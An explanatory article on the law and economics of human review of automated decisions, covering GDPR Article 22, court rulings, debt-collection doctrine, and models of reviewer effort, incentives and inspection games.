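# The economics of human review of AI decisions in medicine, credit and content moderation

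## When a human must approve an AI decision, and what counts as review

In human review of AI decisions, a person, called the reviewer, must approve what an automated system proposes before it takes effect, or reconsider the result when someone complains. Legislators and regulators require it in fields where a wrong output can deprive a person of treatment, a loan or a place to speak, and many companies write it into contracts or adopt it voluntarily.

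A reviewer can approve an AI decision in a second or two, but checking it can take many minutes that an employer has to pay for, and if the system is accurate, the check usually finds no error. Approval by itself is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked the decision. The economics of human review concerns how reviewers' willingness to check depends on the time available for each case, pay, the information on the screen, freedom to disagree with the system, liability for mistakes, and the chance that a missed error will be discovered.

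A law that Washington State passed in 2026 requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny someone a healthcare benefit. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) describes it as part of a surge of American "human-in-the-loop" laws, which keep a person involved at some point in an automated process.

German banks buy credit scores from SCHUFA, a private agency that estimates how likely an applicant is to repay. SCHUFA has maintained that it only supplies information and that the banks make the decisions. When a loan officer signs a refusal, it is, at least formally, a human decision.

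Content moderators on social media often work for subcontractors. After an automated system flags a post as possibly harmful, a moderator must look at it and judge the harm within seconds, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

### Approval beforehand and review on request

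In all three examples, a person reviews the decision before it takes effect. Other rules require human review only when someone challenges the decision. For example, Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars platforms from relying on automation alone to handle users' complaints about removed posts. Khan finds American bills of both kinds, and notes that their wording often makes it hard to tell whether a human takes part from the start or only on appeal.

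If a human must approve every decision before it takes effect, the cost of reviewers grows with the number of decisions, and so does the temptation to shorten each review. Review on request costs the company less when fewer people complain, but people who do not know that a machine decided their case, or who lack the time to contest it, never reach a reviewer.

Errors are also easier to find on appeal than when approving a stream of outputs in advance with no hint which one is wrong, because the person contesting a decision usually points to the supposed mistake and often sends new documents. This is one reason to be careful with the overturn rate, the share of challenged decisions reversed on appeal. It covers only the cases people chose to contest, which may be far worse, or simply better argued, than the rest.

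The EDPS focuses on oversight before an output takes effect, because a reviewer can still prevent harm at that point. It treats sampling, in which staff examine a selection of past decisions, as a practical compromise when volumes are high, but warns that harm in the sampled cases may already have happened and that people outside the sample can suffer the same errors without anyone noticing.

### Substantive and ceremonial review

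Review is substantive when the reviewer is clearly less likely to approve a wrong output than a right one. If the two probabilities are about equal, the review is ceremonial, because approval does not depend on whether the output is right.

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops or corrects. A reviewer overrides an AI output by deciding to depart from it, and the override rate is the share of all outputs that reviewers override, rightly or wrongly. Companies can calculate the override rate from their logs, but the catch rate is much harder to measure because someone has to establish independently which outputs were wrong.

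A reviewer's override rate is a poor substitute for the share of the system's mistakes the reviewer catches, because an attentive reviewer and a careless one can have similar override rates. In an invented example, two offices each handle 1,000 cases. Office A has an accurate system that makes 20 mistakes, and an attentive reviewer. Office B has a weak system that makes 200 mistakes, and a reviewer who approves nearly everything and occasionally overrides a case more or less at random.

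| | Output wrong | Output right | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A: overridden | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Office A: approved | 4 | 976 | 980 |
| Office B: overridden | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Office B: approved | 196 | 784 | 980 |

An ordinary log contains only the last column, the override rate, which is 2% in both offices. In office A, the reviewer approves 99.6% of the right outputs but only 20% of the wrong ones, which is substantive review with a catch rate of 80%. In office B, the reviewer approves 98% of outputs whether they are right or wrong, so the catch rate is 2% and 196 people receive wrong decisions signed by a human.

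The arithmetic behind the table is short. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides by mistake. Then

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The override rate alone cannot determine three unknowns. It becomes more useful if somebody separately measures the system's error rate, *e*, because the catch rate cannot be higher than the override rate divided by *e*. Office B overrides 2% of cases and its system errs in 20%, so even if every override is correct, its reviewer catches only a tenth of the mistakes. For office A, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 100%, which rules nothing out.

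Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that officers followed its recommendations 95% of the time. The European Data Protection Supervisor questions whether the officers exercised their own judgment, but concedes that the figure may also reflect trust in the tool. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how often VioGén was wrong. A 5% override rate is compatible with perfect review if the system erred in 5% of cases, but if it erred in 25%, officers caught at most a fifth of the errors.

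A high override rate does not prove that review is substantive either. A reviewer who rejects every output has a catch rate of 100% without telling right outputs from wrong ones. Even substantive review does not always improve results. If a system errs in 10 cases out of 1,000, and a reviewer catches 8 of those errors but also overrides 5% of the right outputs, the reviewer corrects 8 decisions and spoils about 50. The EDPS therefore sets a more demanding standard for "effective" oversight, which requires human involvement to have a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Oversight without substantive review is unlikely to meet that standard.

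### Article 22 and the reason to add a person

The most influential legal test is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

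A human can therefore enter at two points, with very different consequences. A person who takes a real part in the decision beforehand removes it from Article 22 altogether. A person who steps in afterwards is a safeguard for decisions that remain inside it. The first arrangement gives a company a motive to place somebody in the process, and nothing in the word "solely" fixes how much that somebody must do. (EU consumer-credit law has its own right to human intervention, which builds on the second.)

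The EU's data protection authorities wrote in guidelines adopted in 2018 that a company cannot escape Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. The oversight must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and that person should consider all the relevant data. For review on request, the authorities ask for a thorough assessment that includes anything the affected person has added. They set no minimum time for either kind of review. They also want companies to record how far and at what stage a human takes part, in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing.

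The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered the question of influence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A woman identified only as OQ was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and to delete entries she considered false. The agency gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. When Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to act, she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether the score itself could be an automated decision even though a bank made the final decision on the loan.

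The court held that calculating a credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22. The article applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to cover the calculation of a probability, and the calculation was plainly automatic. The effect was significant because the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank "draws strongly" on the score, and that an insufficient one leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's act counted as a decision, the agency would escape Article 22, and the applicant could not learn how the score was produced, since the bank generally does not have that information.

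The judges examined the pattern of results rather than how any loan officer worked. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for commentary on constitutional law, the outcome depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score. The outcome could therefore differ for a lender that used the same score differently.

The SCHUFA test also differs from the one in the table of 1,000 cases. It measures how much the machine's output determines the decision, which is easier to establish in court than whether reviewers can tell good outputs from bad ones. A bank's staff might nearly always follow a low score because they never check it, or because they check carefully and the low scores are nearly always sound. The score plays a determining role either way, even though the quality of review differs.

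In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of human reviewers in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its software only flagged suspicious patterns and that employees of a risk team in Kraków made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court required Uber to produce evidence about these employees and ruled against it because it had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had, or that anyone had spoken to the drivers. The judges concluded that the human contribution was little more than symbolic.

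In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups that opposes the rewrite, says it would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Companies could then treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a person could take the same decision, and EDRi fears that human intervention would become a formality. An early compromise text among the member states seems to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can start once the European Parliament has settled its own position, White reports in *EU member states finalize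 negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

### Authority, competence and the freedom to override

Britain has moved away from the EU's model. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the general prohibition with a general permission, subject to safeguards, and keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Unlike the GDPR, it also defines a solely automated decision, as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision comes from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Parliament did not otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation which cases qualify.

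California's privacy regulator set a more detailed test in its rules on automated decision-making, which took effect in January 2026. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including those in lending and healthcare, have until January 2027 to comply. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any of these conditions is not met, the business must notify people and, in many cases, let them opt out. It can avoid the opt-out by offering an appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the decision, so here too a company can choose whether to pay for human review before decisions are made or on appeal.

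The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that builds a system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the builder of a "high-risk" system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

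These duties do not yet apply. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks legislation, records a provisional agreement of 7 May 2026 to give the postponed parts of the Act fixed starting dates. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives those dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include assessing a person's creditworthiness, and the later date is for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates. Ordinary content moderation is not on the list, so Article 14 will not apply to most moderators' work.

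A reviewer's power to override an algorithm can have little effect if managers discourage overrides. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers could change the classification, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. It also reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An adviser working under such a manager gains nothing from a correct override and risks getting into trouble.

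The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers services such as ride-hailing and delivery, is unusual in addressing this risk directly. A platform must have enough staff to oversee its automated decisions about workers. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override the system, and Article 10 protects them against dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing so. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

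The protection covers only people who oversee decisions about platform workers, not a bank's loan officer or an insurer's doctor. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, point out that the directive, the AI Act and the GDPR together do not cover every algorithmic management tool in conventional employment. They want the planned Quality Jobs Act to guarantee independent human review.

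Khan sorts American bills on human review into four groups, from those that merely require some review to those that reserve whole tasks for people. Virginia's 2025 law on criminal justice is among the least demanding, requiring "human involvement" in critical decisions. A proposed federal Right to Override Act would let healthcare workers reject a clinical system's output when their professional judgment favours doing so. A California bill on employment decisions would go further and make the reviewer gather independent evidence about the worker, so the reviewer could not comply without doing some checking. Another California bill, on critical infrastructure, once included a ban on performance metrics that might push workers to accept a model's recommendation. A later version dropped the ban, although it was the provision that most directly addressed reviewers' daily incentives.

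Khan describes bills that exempt a business from disclosing that AI wrote a healthcare document if a human has reviewed it, and warns that a cursory review can then become "an escape clause". The exemption is worth money to the business, which gains no more from a long review than from a short one.

The table below compares what the general tests examine. A dash means that the text or ruling does not address the point expressly.

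| Test | Authority | Competence | Information | Time | Actual influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators' 2018 guidelines on Article 22 | Power to change the decision | Yes | All relevant data | – | Yes |
| SCHUFA ruling, 2023 | – | – | – | – | Whether the score plays a determining role |
| Amsterdam ruling on Uber, 2023 | – | Qualifications and knowledge | Contact with the driver | – | More than a symbolic act |
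| UK Act, 2025 | – | – | – | – | "Meaningful" involvement, extent of profiling |
| California rules | Power to make or change the decision | Able to interpret the output | Output and other relevant information | – | Decision rests on the person's own analysis |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Power to disregard, reverse or stop | Competence and training | Output and the system's limits | Only "support" | – |
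| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Power to override, with job protection | Competence and training | – | Only sufficient staff | – |

### How long the reviewer looked

Almost none of the rules in the table address how much time a reviewer must have. An employer can comply with a rule that requires an expert with full authority and a complete file, yet give that expert only forty seconds. The EDPS, whose paper is expressly not a legal interpretation, lists time as a separate measure that organisations should take. It observes that companies usually install automated systems to decide faster, so reviewers are under time pressure from the start. The time needed depends on the question. Confirming that a picture shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence.

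The paper builds on four conditions from Sterz and colleagues (2024): the reviewer needs the means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override when appropriate, and "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing the risk. The paper's main example, Robodebt, shows how an organisation's targets can undermine the last condition. Under this Australian government scheme, which ran between 2016 and 2019, a computer compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and staff were formally responsible for checking the resulting debt notices. According to the EDPS, the staff had the power and understanding to stop a wrong notice. But many processed notices without proper review, because management's policy and performance targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy.

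American courts faced a similar problem decades ago in consumer debt collection. A letter from a lawyer frightens people more than one from a collection agency, so agencies have a reason to put a lawyer's name on as many letters as possible. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids collectors from falsely implying that a communication comes from an attorney. Judges developed a requirement of "meaningful attorney involvement" from that ban.

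The leading case is *Clomon v. Jackson*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 1993. Philip Jackson worked part-time as general counsel to a collection agency. He approved the wording of its form letters, and the agency's computer printed them with a copy of his signature and sent out about a million a year. Christ Clomon received a series of these letters over a debt of $9.42. Jackson had never looked at Clomon's file or seen the individual letters. The court held that the letters were misleading, because a lawyer's signature implies that the lawyer has considered the particular debtor's case and formed a view on it, and Jackson had approved only the template.

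The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied the doctrine to lawsuits in 2014, when it sued the Georgia law firm Frederick J. Hanna & Associates. The CFPB alleged that software and support staff prepared the firm's suits, that lawyers typically spent less than a minute on each before signing, and that one lawyer had signed about 130,000 in two years. At 250 working days a year, that is 260 suits a day, or less than two minutes each in an eight-hour day spent on nothing else. The firm argued that the doctrine did not cover court filings, but in 2015 the judge disagreed and let the case proceed. The firm settled at the end of that year, so the CFPB's figures were never tested at trial. It agreed to pay $3.1 million and to stop filing suits unless its lawyers had reviewed specified documents showing that the debt was real.

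In *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler*, a private lawsuit in New Jersey, a lawyer at the defendant firm had approved 673 complaints in one day, spending about four seconds on the one against Bock. In 2014 the district judge found that this was not meaningful involvement and rejected the firm's defence that staff and software had already screened the claim. An appeals court set the judgment aside in 2016 on the separate ground that the judge should first have decided whether Bock had standing to sue.

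A firm's defence can still succeed when others prepared the documents its lawyers signed. In 2018 the CFPB lost a comparable case against the firm Weltman, Weinberg & Reis. After a trial with an advisory jury, an Ohio judge found that the bureau had failed to prove that the firm's lawyers lacked meaningful involvement. The courts have never set a minimum review time, and a firm that can show what its lawyers contributed earlier in the process has a chance of winning even if they sign each document quickly.

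The doctrine gets closer to the reviewer's conduct than any test in the table because the wrong it addresses is a false claim of review. Article 22 concerns how a decision was made. In the debt cases, the signature is a statement to the debtor that a lawyer has reviewed the case, so a court has to ask what the lawyer read and for how long. The remedy against Hanna likewise named documents to be read before each signature. Even these cases did not measure a catch rate. Four seconds of review is strong evidence that nobody checked, but it does not show how many of the 673 complaints were wrong.

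### Rules and conduct

Legal texts show what a reviewer must be able to do and, in cases like Uber's, who has to prove it, but they are poor evidence of what reviewers actually do. Jackson's letters and the four-second review came to light because someone sued and could demand testimony and records, and the 95% figure for VioGén came from outside auditors. Companies themselves write the impact assessments that the GDPR requires, and these usually describe a planned process.

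Office B, with its 196 approved mistakes, could satisfy most of the tests in the second table. Its reviewer might be well trained, have full authority to override, see the whole file and be protected from dismissal, yet still approve 98% of the machine's outputs. A court applying the SCHUFA test would find that the machine's output nearly always prevails in both office A and office B. To tell the offices apart, someone has to find the wrong outputs and count how many each reviewer stopped.

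## Economic models of a reviewer's effort

The reviewers in offices A and B could have the same training and authority and still behave differently. To find out why, an economist would look at how much time and effort a check takes, what it prevents, and who benefits from it.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the AI's error rate and *q* the catch rate when the reviewer checks (the *e* and *c* of the override formula above). *L* is the loss from an error that nobody catches, and *c* now stands for the cost of checking one case. The chance that a case contains an error the reviewer would catch is *p* × *q*. If we count everyone's gains and losses, checking therefore pays when

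*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Whoever decides how much to check may bear only part of the loss. When an insurer wrongly refuses a treatment, most of the harm falls on the patient. If the decider bears a share *s* of the loss, checking pays the decider only when

*s* × *p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

In an invented example, a doctor who costs $150 an hour needs ten minutes per case, so each check costs $25. The check catches 70% of errors, and the doctor's employer bears 5% of the loss.

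| AI error rate | Loss per missed error | Value of a check to society | Value to the firm | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $350 | $4.90 | $0.25 | $25 |
| 2% | $10,000 | $140 | $7 | $25 |
| 0.2% | $10,000 | $14 | $0.70 | $25 |

A full check costs the firm $25. When a missed error costs $350, the check costs more than it saves, even for society as a whole. When a missed error costs $10,000, the check is worth $140 to society but only $7 to the firm, so the firm prefers that the reviewer sign without checking. The firm would have to bear about 18% of the loss before checking paid. If the AI's error rate then falls to 0.2%, a law that requires a full check of every case makes the firm spend $25 to prevent $14 of expected harm.

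These figures overstate the value of the reviewer's checks because they leave out correct outputs that the reviewer overrides by mistake. If the reviewer overrides 1% of correct outputs and each mistake costs $1,000, the value of a check falls by about $10 in every row.

Any firm that sets a review time implicitly puts a price on harms such as a delayed treatment or a deleted post, even though they are hard to price. With a 2% error rate, a firm that declines to spend $25 on a check is acting as if a missed error costs it less than about $1,800.

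### How long to check

A reviewer can also vary the length of a check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this with a formula from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden things. If a decision contains an error, the reviewer finds it within *V* minutes with probability 1 − exp(−*V*/*k*), where *k* is the average time it takes to find one. Each extra minute adds less to this probability than the one before, so a sensible reviewer stops when another minute costs more than it is likely to save.

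In the example, a catch rate of 70% after ten minutes implies that *k* is about 8.3 minutes. A loss of $10,000 equals 4,000 minutes of the doctor's time. If correcting an error costs nothing, the formula gives these results for a reviewer who cares about the whole loss:

| AI error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Decisions still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 minutes | 98% | 0.21% |
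| 2% | 19 minutes | 90% | 0.21% |
| 0.2% | None | 0% | 0.20% |

When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the reviewer spends 13 fewer minutes on each case, but just as many people receive wrong decisions. Lijo shows that the number of wrong decisions stays the same until the AI is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile, which in the example happens at an error rate of about 0.21%. The firm that bears 5% of the loss reaches that point at about 4%, so at 2% it would not pay for even one minute of checking.

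The catch rate falls as the AI improves, even though this reviewer is perfectly conscientious, so a low catch rate does not prove negligence if the system rarely errs. The exact numbers depend on the detection formula. Lijo finds that with other formulas, the share of wrong decisions changes as the AI improves instead of staying constant.

### The firm's staffing and the reviewer's effort

The firm decides how many reviewers to hire, and each reviewer decides how to use the time available. At ten minutes per case, a reviewer can handle 48 cases in an eight-hour day. If 200 cases arrive, the reviewer has only 2.4 minutes for each, and the catch rate in the example drops from 70% to 25% no matter how hard the reviewer works.

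*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of material keeps exceeding what reviewers can handle. It assumes that reviewers' capacity grows slowly, that outsiders can easily submit more material, and that reviewers or their employers are held responsible for errors that are discovered. These conditions fit a social media platform better than a bank, which receives far fewer loan applications than a platform receives posts.

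Even with enough time, a reviewer's own calculation differs from the firm's. The $25 comes out of the employer's budget. A salaried reviewer pays for a check in effort and in falling behind on the throughput quota, the number of cases the employer expects in a given time. A missed error costs the reviewer something only if it comes to light and someone traces it back. Let *d* be the chance of that, *F* the cost to the reviewer when it happens, and *h* the trouble of an override, such as writing a justification or arguing with a manager. Checking pays the reviewer when

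*p* × *q* × (*d* × *F* − *h*) > the reviewer's cost of effort

Suppose that the AI errs in 2% of cases, a reviewer who approves an error has a 5% chance of being found out, the consequences are as bad for the reviewer as losing $2,000, and an override causes them $30 worth of trouble. Checking a case is then worth 98 cents to the reviewer, who will do it only if ten minutes of effort and delay bother them less than losing 98 cents. If the chance of being found out is only 1%, the value is negative, and the reviewer would rather not find the error even if checking took no effort. Polish job-centre advisers whose managers discouraged overrides were in a similar position, and giving them more time per case would not have changed that.

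*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) also gives the worker and the institution separate goals. The worker can do a task alone, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and verify the result. In the paper's main illustration, success earns the worker 8 points and the institution 14, while failure loses them 6 and 12. The worker therefore has less reason to verify than the institution would like.

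In one economic model, a worker's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share of tasks handed to the AI, so the best choice is almost always to hand over all of them or none. Behaviour can therefore change abruptly. Two workers who differ slightly in their ability to spot errors may work in completely different ways, one verifying and the other accepting everything, although neither is lazy or biased. If reviewers behave like this, a team's average catch rate may not match any individual reviewer's rate. The result applies only partly to approval queues, where the reviewer starts from an AI output and cannot choose to do without one.

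### Paying for volume and paying for accuracy

Managers can easily count closed cases, but they cannot see how carefully a reviewer thought about each one. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain that when an employer rewards only the part of a job it can measure, workers put less effort into the rest because their attention is limited. For example, a factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of lower quality.

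Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a building contractor whose customer can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the attention to detail. If the customer pays a bonus for punctuality, the contractor puts all effort into speed, so the customer does better to pay a fixed price with no bonus. This result relies on the assumption that people willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus and, within that limit, do not mind how they divide their effort. The contractor is then happy to divide it as the customer wishes.

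A throughput quota affects reviewers much as piece rates affect factory workers. Without a quota, reviewers lose less by checking carefully, so removing it can work better than adding a reward for quality that nobody can measure. The California bill that once banned certain performance metrics took this approach. Employers can also split the job, so that some employees clear routine cases quickly and others examine difficult ones on a fixed salary without a quota. Piece rates can also work if the employer monitors quality closely.

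The contractor example assumes that the job is worthless without attention to detail, but an unchecked approval still has value if the AI is right 98% of the time. A firm that bears little of the loss from the other 2% of decisions may therefore keep a quota even if it knows that the quota lowers quality.

An employer could instead pay for accuracy, but this becomes expensive when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer receives a bonus for every correct decision and would need $25 to make up for the effort of checking a case. With a 2% error rate, a reviewer who checks nothing still earns the bonus 98% of the time. Checking raises this to 99.4%. The bonus must be about $1,800 per case for that increase of 1.4 percentage points to be worth $25. With a 0.2% error rate, it must be about $18,000.

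Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's finding that companies may struggle more to motivate oversight as their AI systems become more reliable, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, it must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate, to sustain a given level of effort. This also applies if the employer checks only a random sample of decisions and pays a fixed amount for each correct one. Nonlinear schemes, such as a bonus for reaching a certain overall accuracy, may slow the increase, but the necessary pay still grows without limit as errors disappear.

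The proof assumes that an employer can never pay less than zero. A fine of about $1,800 for each missed error would give the reviewer in the example the same incentive as the bonus. A reviewer who checks still misses an error in 0.6% of cases and would pay an average of about $11 per case in fines, which the employer could add to the salary. But if the AI's error rate fell to 0.2%, the fine would have to rise to about $18,000, and few employees would accept that risk for a mistake they might make even when they check. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors among the real cases, so that the reward for attention no longer depends on how often the AI fails.

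### Formal authority and better AI

The laws on human oversight mostly give reviewers the right to decide. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls this formal authority and distinguishes it from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a subordinate proposes a project and a superior can always reject it, but finding out whether the project is good takes effort. A superior who knows nothing about the alternatives does best to approve the proposal if the subordinate's interests are not too different from their own, and the subordinate then has real authority.

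A superior has less reason to investigate when the subordinate is usually well informed and wants roughly the same thing. Urgent decisions and a large number of subordinates also lead to rubber-stamping. A loan officer with only a credit score and a few minutes is in the same position. The officer may have the right to ignore the score but no information to justify doing so. To gain real authority, the officer needs independent evidence and time to read it.

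Aghion and Tirole argue that subordinates have more reason to show initiative when their boss is too busy to interfere, because their ideas are more likely to go through. Software needs no such encouragement, so overloading the person who reviews its proposals reduces control without bringing this benefit.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model to a firm with an AI and a human employee. The AI finds the best option with a certain probability and without effort, while the employee has to work to find it. The better the AI, the less the employee works, because the employee's effort matters less often. The employee works harder when they have the final say, because when the AI has it, the employee's work is useless whenever the AI finds an answer.

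In the simplest version of the model, the firm and the employee want the same thing, and an employee working alone always finds the best option. If the firm adds an AI that finds it half the time, the employee halves their effort. Each now fails half the time, so together they find the best option in only 75% of cases. In this version, the firm is better off without the AI unless the AI is perfect.

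This is an extreme case, because real employees do not always succeed on their own. But it shows why a firm might rationally choose a less reliable AI than it could have. Athey and colleagues also describe conditions under which a firm would want a biased system, because the employee would dislike its recommendations enough to work harder. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models the same tension and also concludes that a better algorithm can produce worse results when combined with a human.

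In the basic model of Athey and colleagues, the AI either finds the right answer or gives none. A reviewer of credit or insurance decisions has a harder task, because wrong outputs look like right ones.

### Errors that the decision hides

The models so far assume that the reviewer knows how often the AI errs. In practice the reviewer has to learn this from experience, and the reviewer's own decisions can prevent that learning. In *Is your machine better than you?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2022) consider a doctor who decides whether to perform biopsies with a machine's advice. The doctor finds out whether the machine was right only when she orders the biopsy.

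In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, a doctor updates their opinion of a machine only from the cases in which they acted. The doctor may therefore never discover whether the machine is better than they are, and may keep overruling it regularly without rejecting it altogether. They may also wrongly conclude that the machine is better. More experience does not necessarily help, because the doctor still learns only from the cases in which they acted.

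Similarly, a bank sees which of its borrowers default, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If a reviewer approves a wrong refusal, the bank may never discover the mistake. The reviewer is therefore less likely to be caught, and may also come to believe that the AI is more accurate than it is.

Overestimating an AI's accuracy can lose more time than underestimating it. In one of Lijo's examples, finding an error takes five minutes on average, and missing one loses ten hours. A reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times as accurate as it is saves about 12 minutes per task by checking less, but if the AI errs often enough, the extra missed errors bring the total loss to 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who underestimates the AI by the same factor loses only about seven minutes.

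Lijo tested these ideas on AI reviewers, which checked nine figures in AI-written briefs against company filings. Their instructions stated the costs of checking and of mistakes. When the reviewers knew the true error rate, they checked more figures as it rose, though they tended to check all the figures or none. When Lijo told them that errors were ten times rarer than they were, they checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate. The experiment shows that a false belief about the error rate can be enough to undermine review, but human reviewers may react differently.

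A firm also has to check many cases to establish that checking is unnecessary. In the $10,000 example, the error rate has to be below about 0.21%. To be 95% confident of that, the firm would have to audit about 1,440 cases in a row carefully without finding an error. It would have to repeat the audit after any change to the system or the kind of case that might affect accuracy.

### Inspection games and deterrence

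A reviewer has less reason to check when errors are rare. Economists have long studied this problem in inspection games, in which an inspector decides whether to inspect and another person decides whether to break a rule. If nobody broke the rule, inspections would be wasted effort, but without inspections everyone would break it. In the usual solution, both sides therefore act unpredictably, and some violations and inspections always occur.

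Suppose an employee saves $10 worth of effort by cutting corners and loses $50 if an inspector catches it. An inspection costs the inspector $20 and earns $100 if it finds something. The employee is indifferent between cutting corners and working properly when the chance of inspection is 20%, and the inspector is indifferent about inspecting when the employee cuts corners 20% of the time. If the employer doubles the penalty to $100, inspections fall to 10%, but the employee still cuts corners 20% of the time.

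Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, suggests that this may explain why many field studies failed to find that harsher punishment reduces crime. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the same reasoning to training one AI model to produce answers and another to audit them. They find that stronger penalties for wrong answers can weaken the incentive to audit. They add that the two models do not generally settle at the balance point, and they propose adjusting the rewards as the models' behaviour changes.

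Only half of the inspection game applies when a loan officer reviews a credit-scoring model. Rare errors discourage the officer from checking, but the possibility of a check does not make the model err less. The full game fits the relationship between reviewers, who may be tempted to sign without reading, and the employer or regulator who audits them.

The outcome changes if the inspector can announce a strategy and credibly commit to it, a case discussed in *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002). In the example with the $50 penalty, an employer who commits to inspecting slightly more than 20% of the time makes cutting corners unprofitable. Employees then do the work properly because they expect inspections. Almost every inspection finds nothing, so an accountant might wrongly conclude that the employer should stop inspecting.

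The simple formula *p* × *q* × *L* ignores the extra care people take when they expect review. A software vendor may test its product more thoroughly if it knows that a hospital will examine the outputs, and this care appears in the hospital's records only as a low error rate. The possibility of review can therefore be worth more than the errors review catches, but only if the people whose work may be reviewed believe that someone will check it.

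### Ethics, catastrophes and clusters

Many reviewers check because they think it is right, even if nobody would notice a missed error. A doctor, for example, may care about the patient. Holmstrom and Milgrom expect people to do some good work without a bonus. Professional ethics can be added to the reviewer's calculation above as the amount the reviewer would pay to avoid approving a wrong output. If a reviewer would pay $1,000 to avoid harming a patient, the value of a check rises from 98 cents to about $15. That may be enough to get a salaried doctor with free time to check, but perhaps not one who is 50 cases behind.

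AI can also change who agrees to review. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models academic peer reviewers, who can decline a request, do the work properly or let an AI do it. Once AI is good enough, less conscientious people who would have declined before now accept requests and let the AI do the work. The journal gains reviewers, but their average effort falls. The same could happen when a company hires reviewers for a job that is mostly approving AI outputs, although salaried work differs from unpaid peer review.

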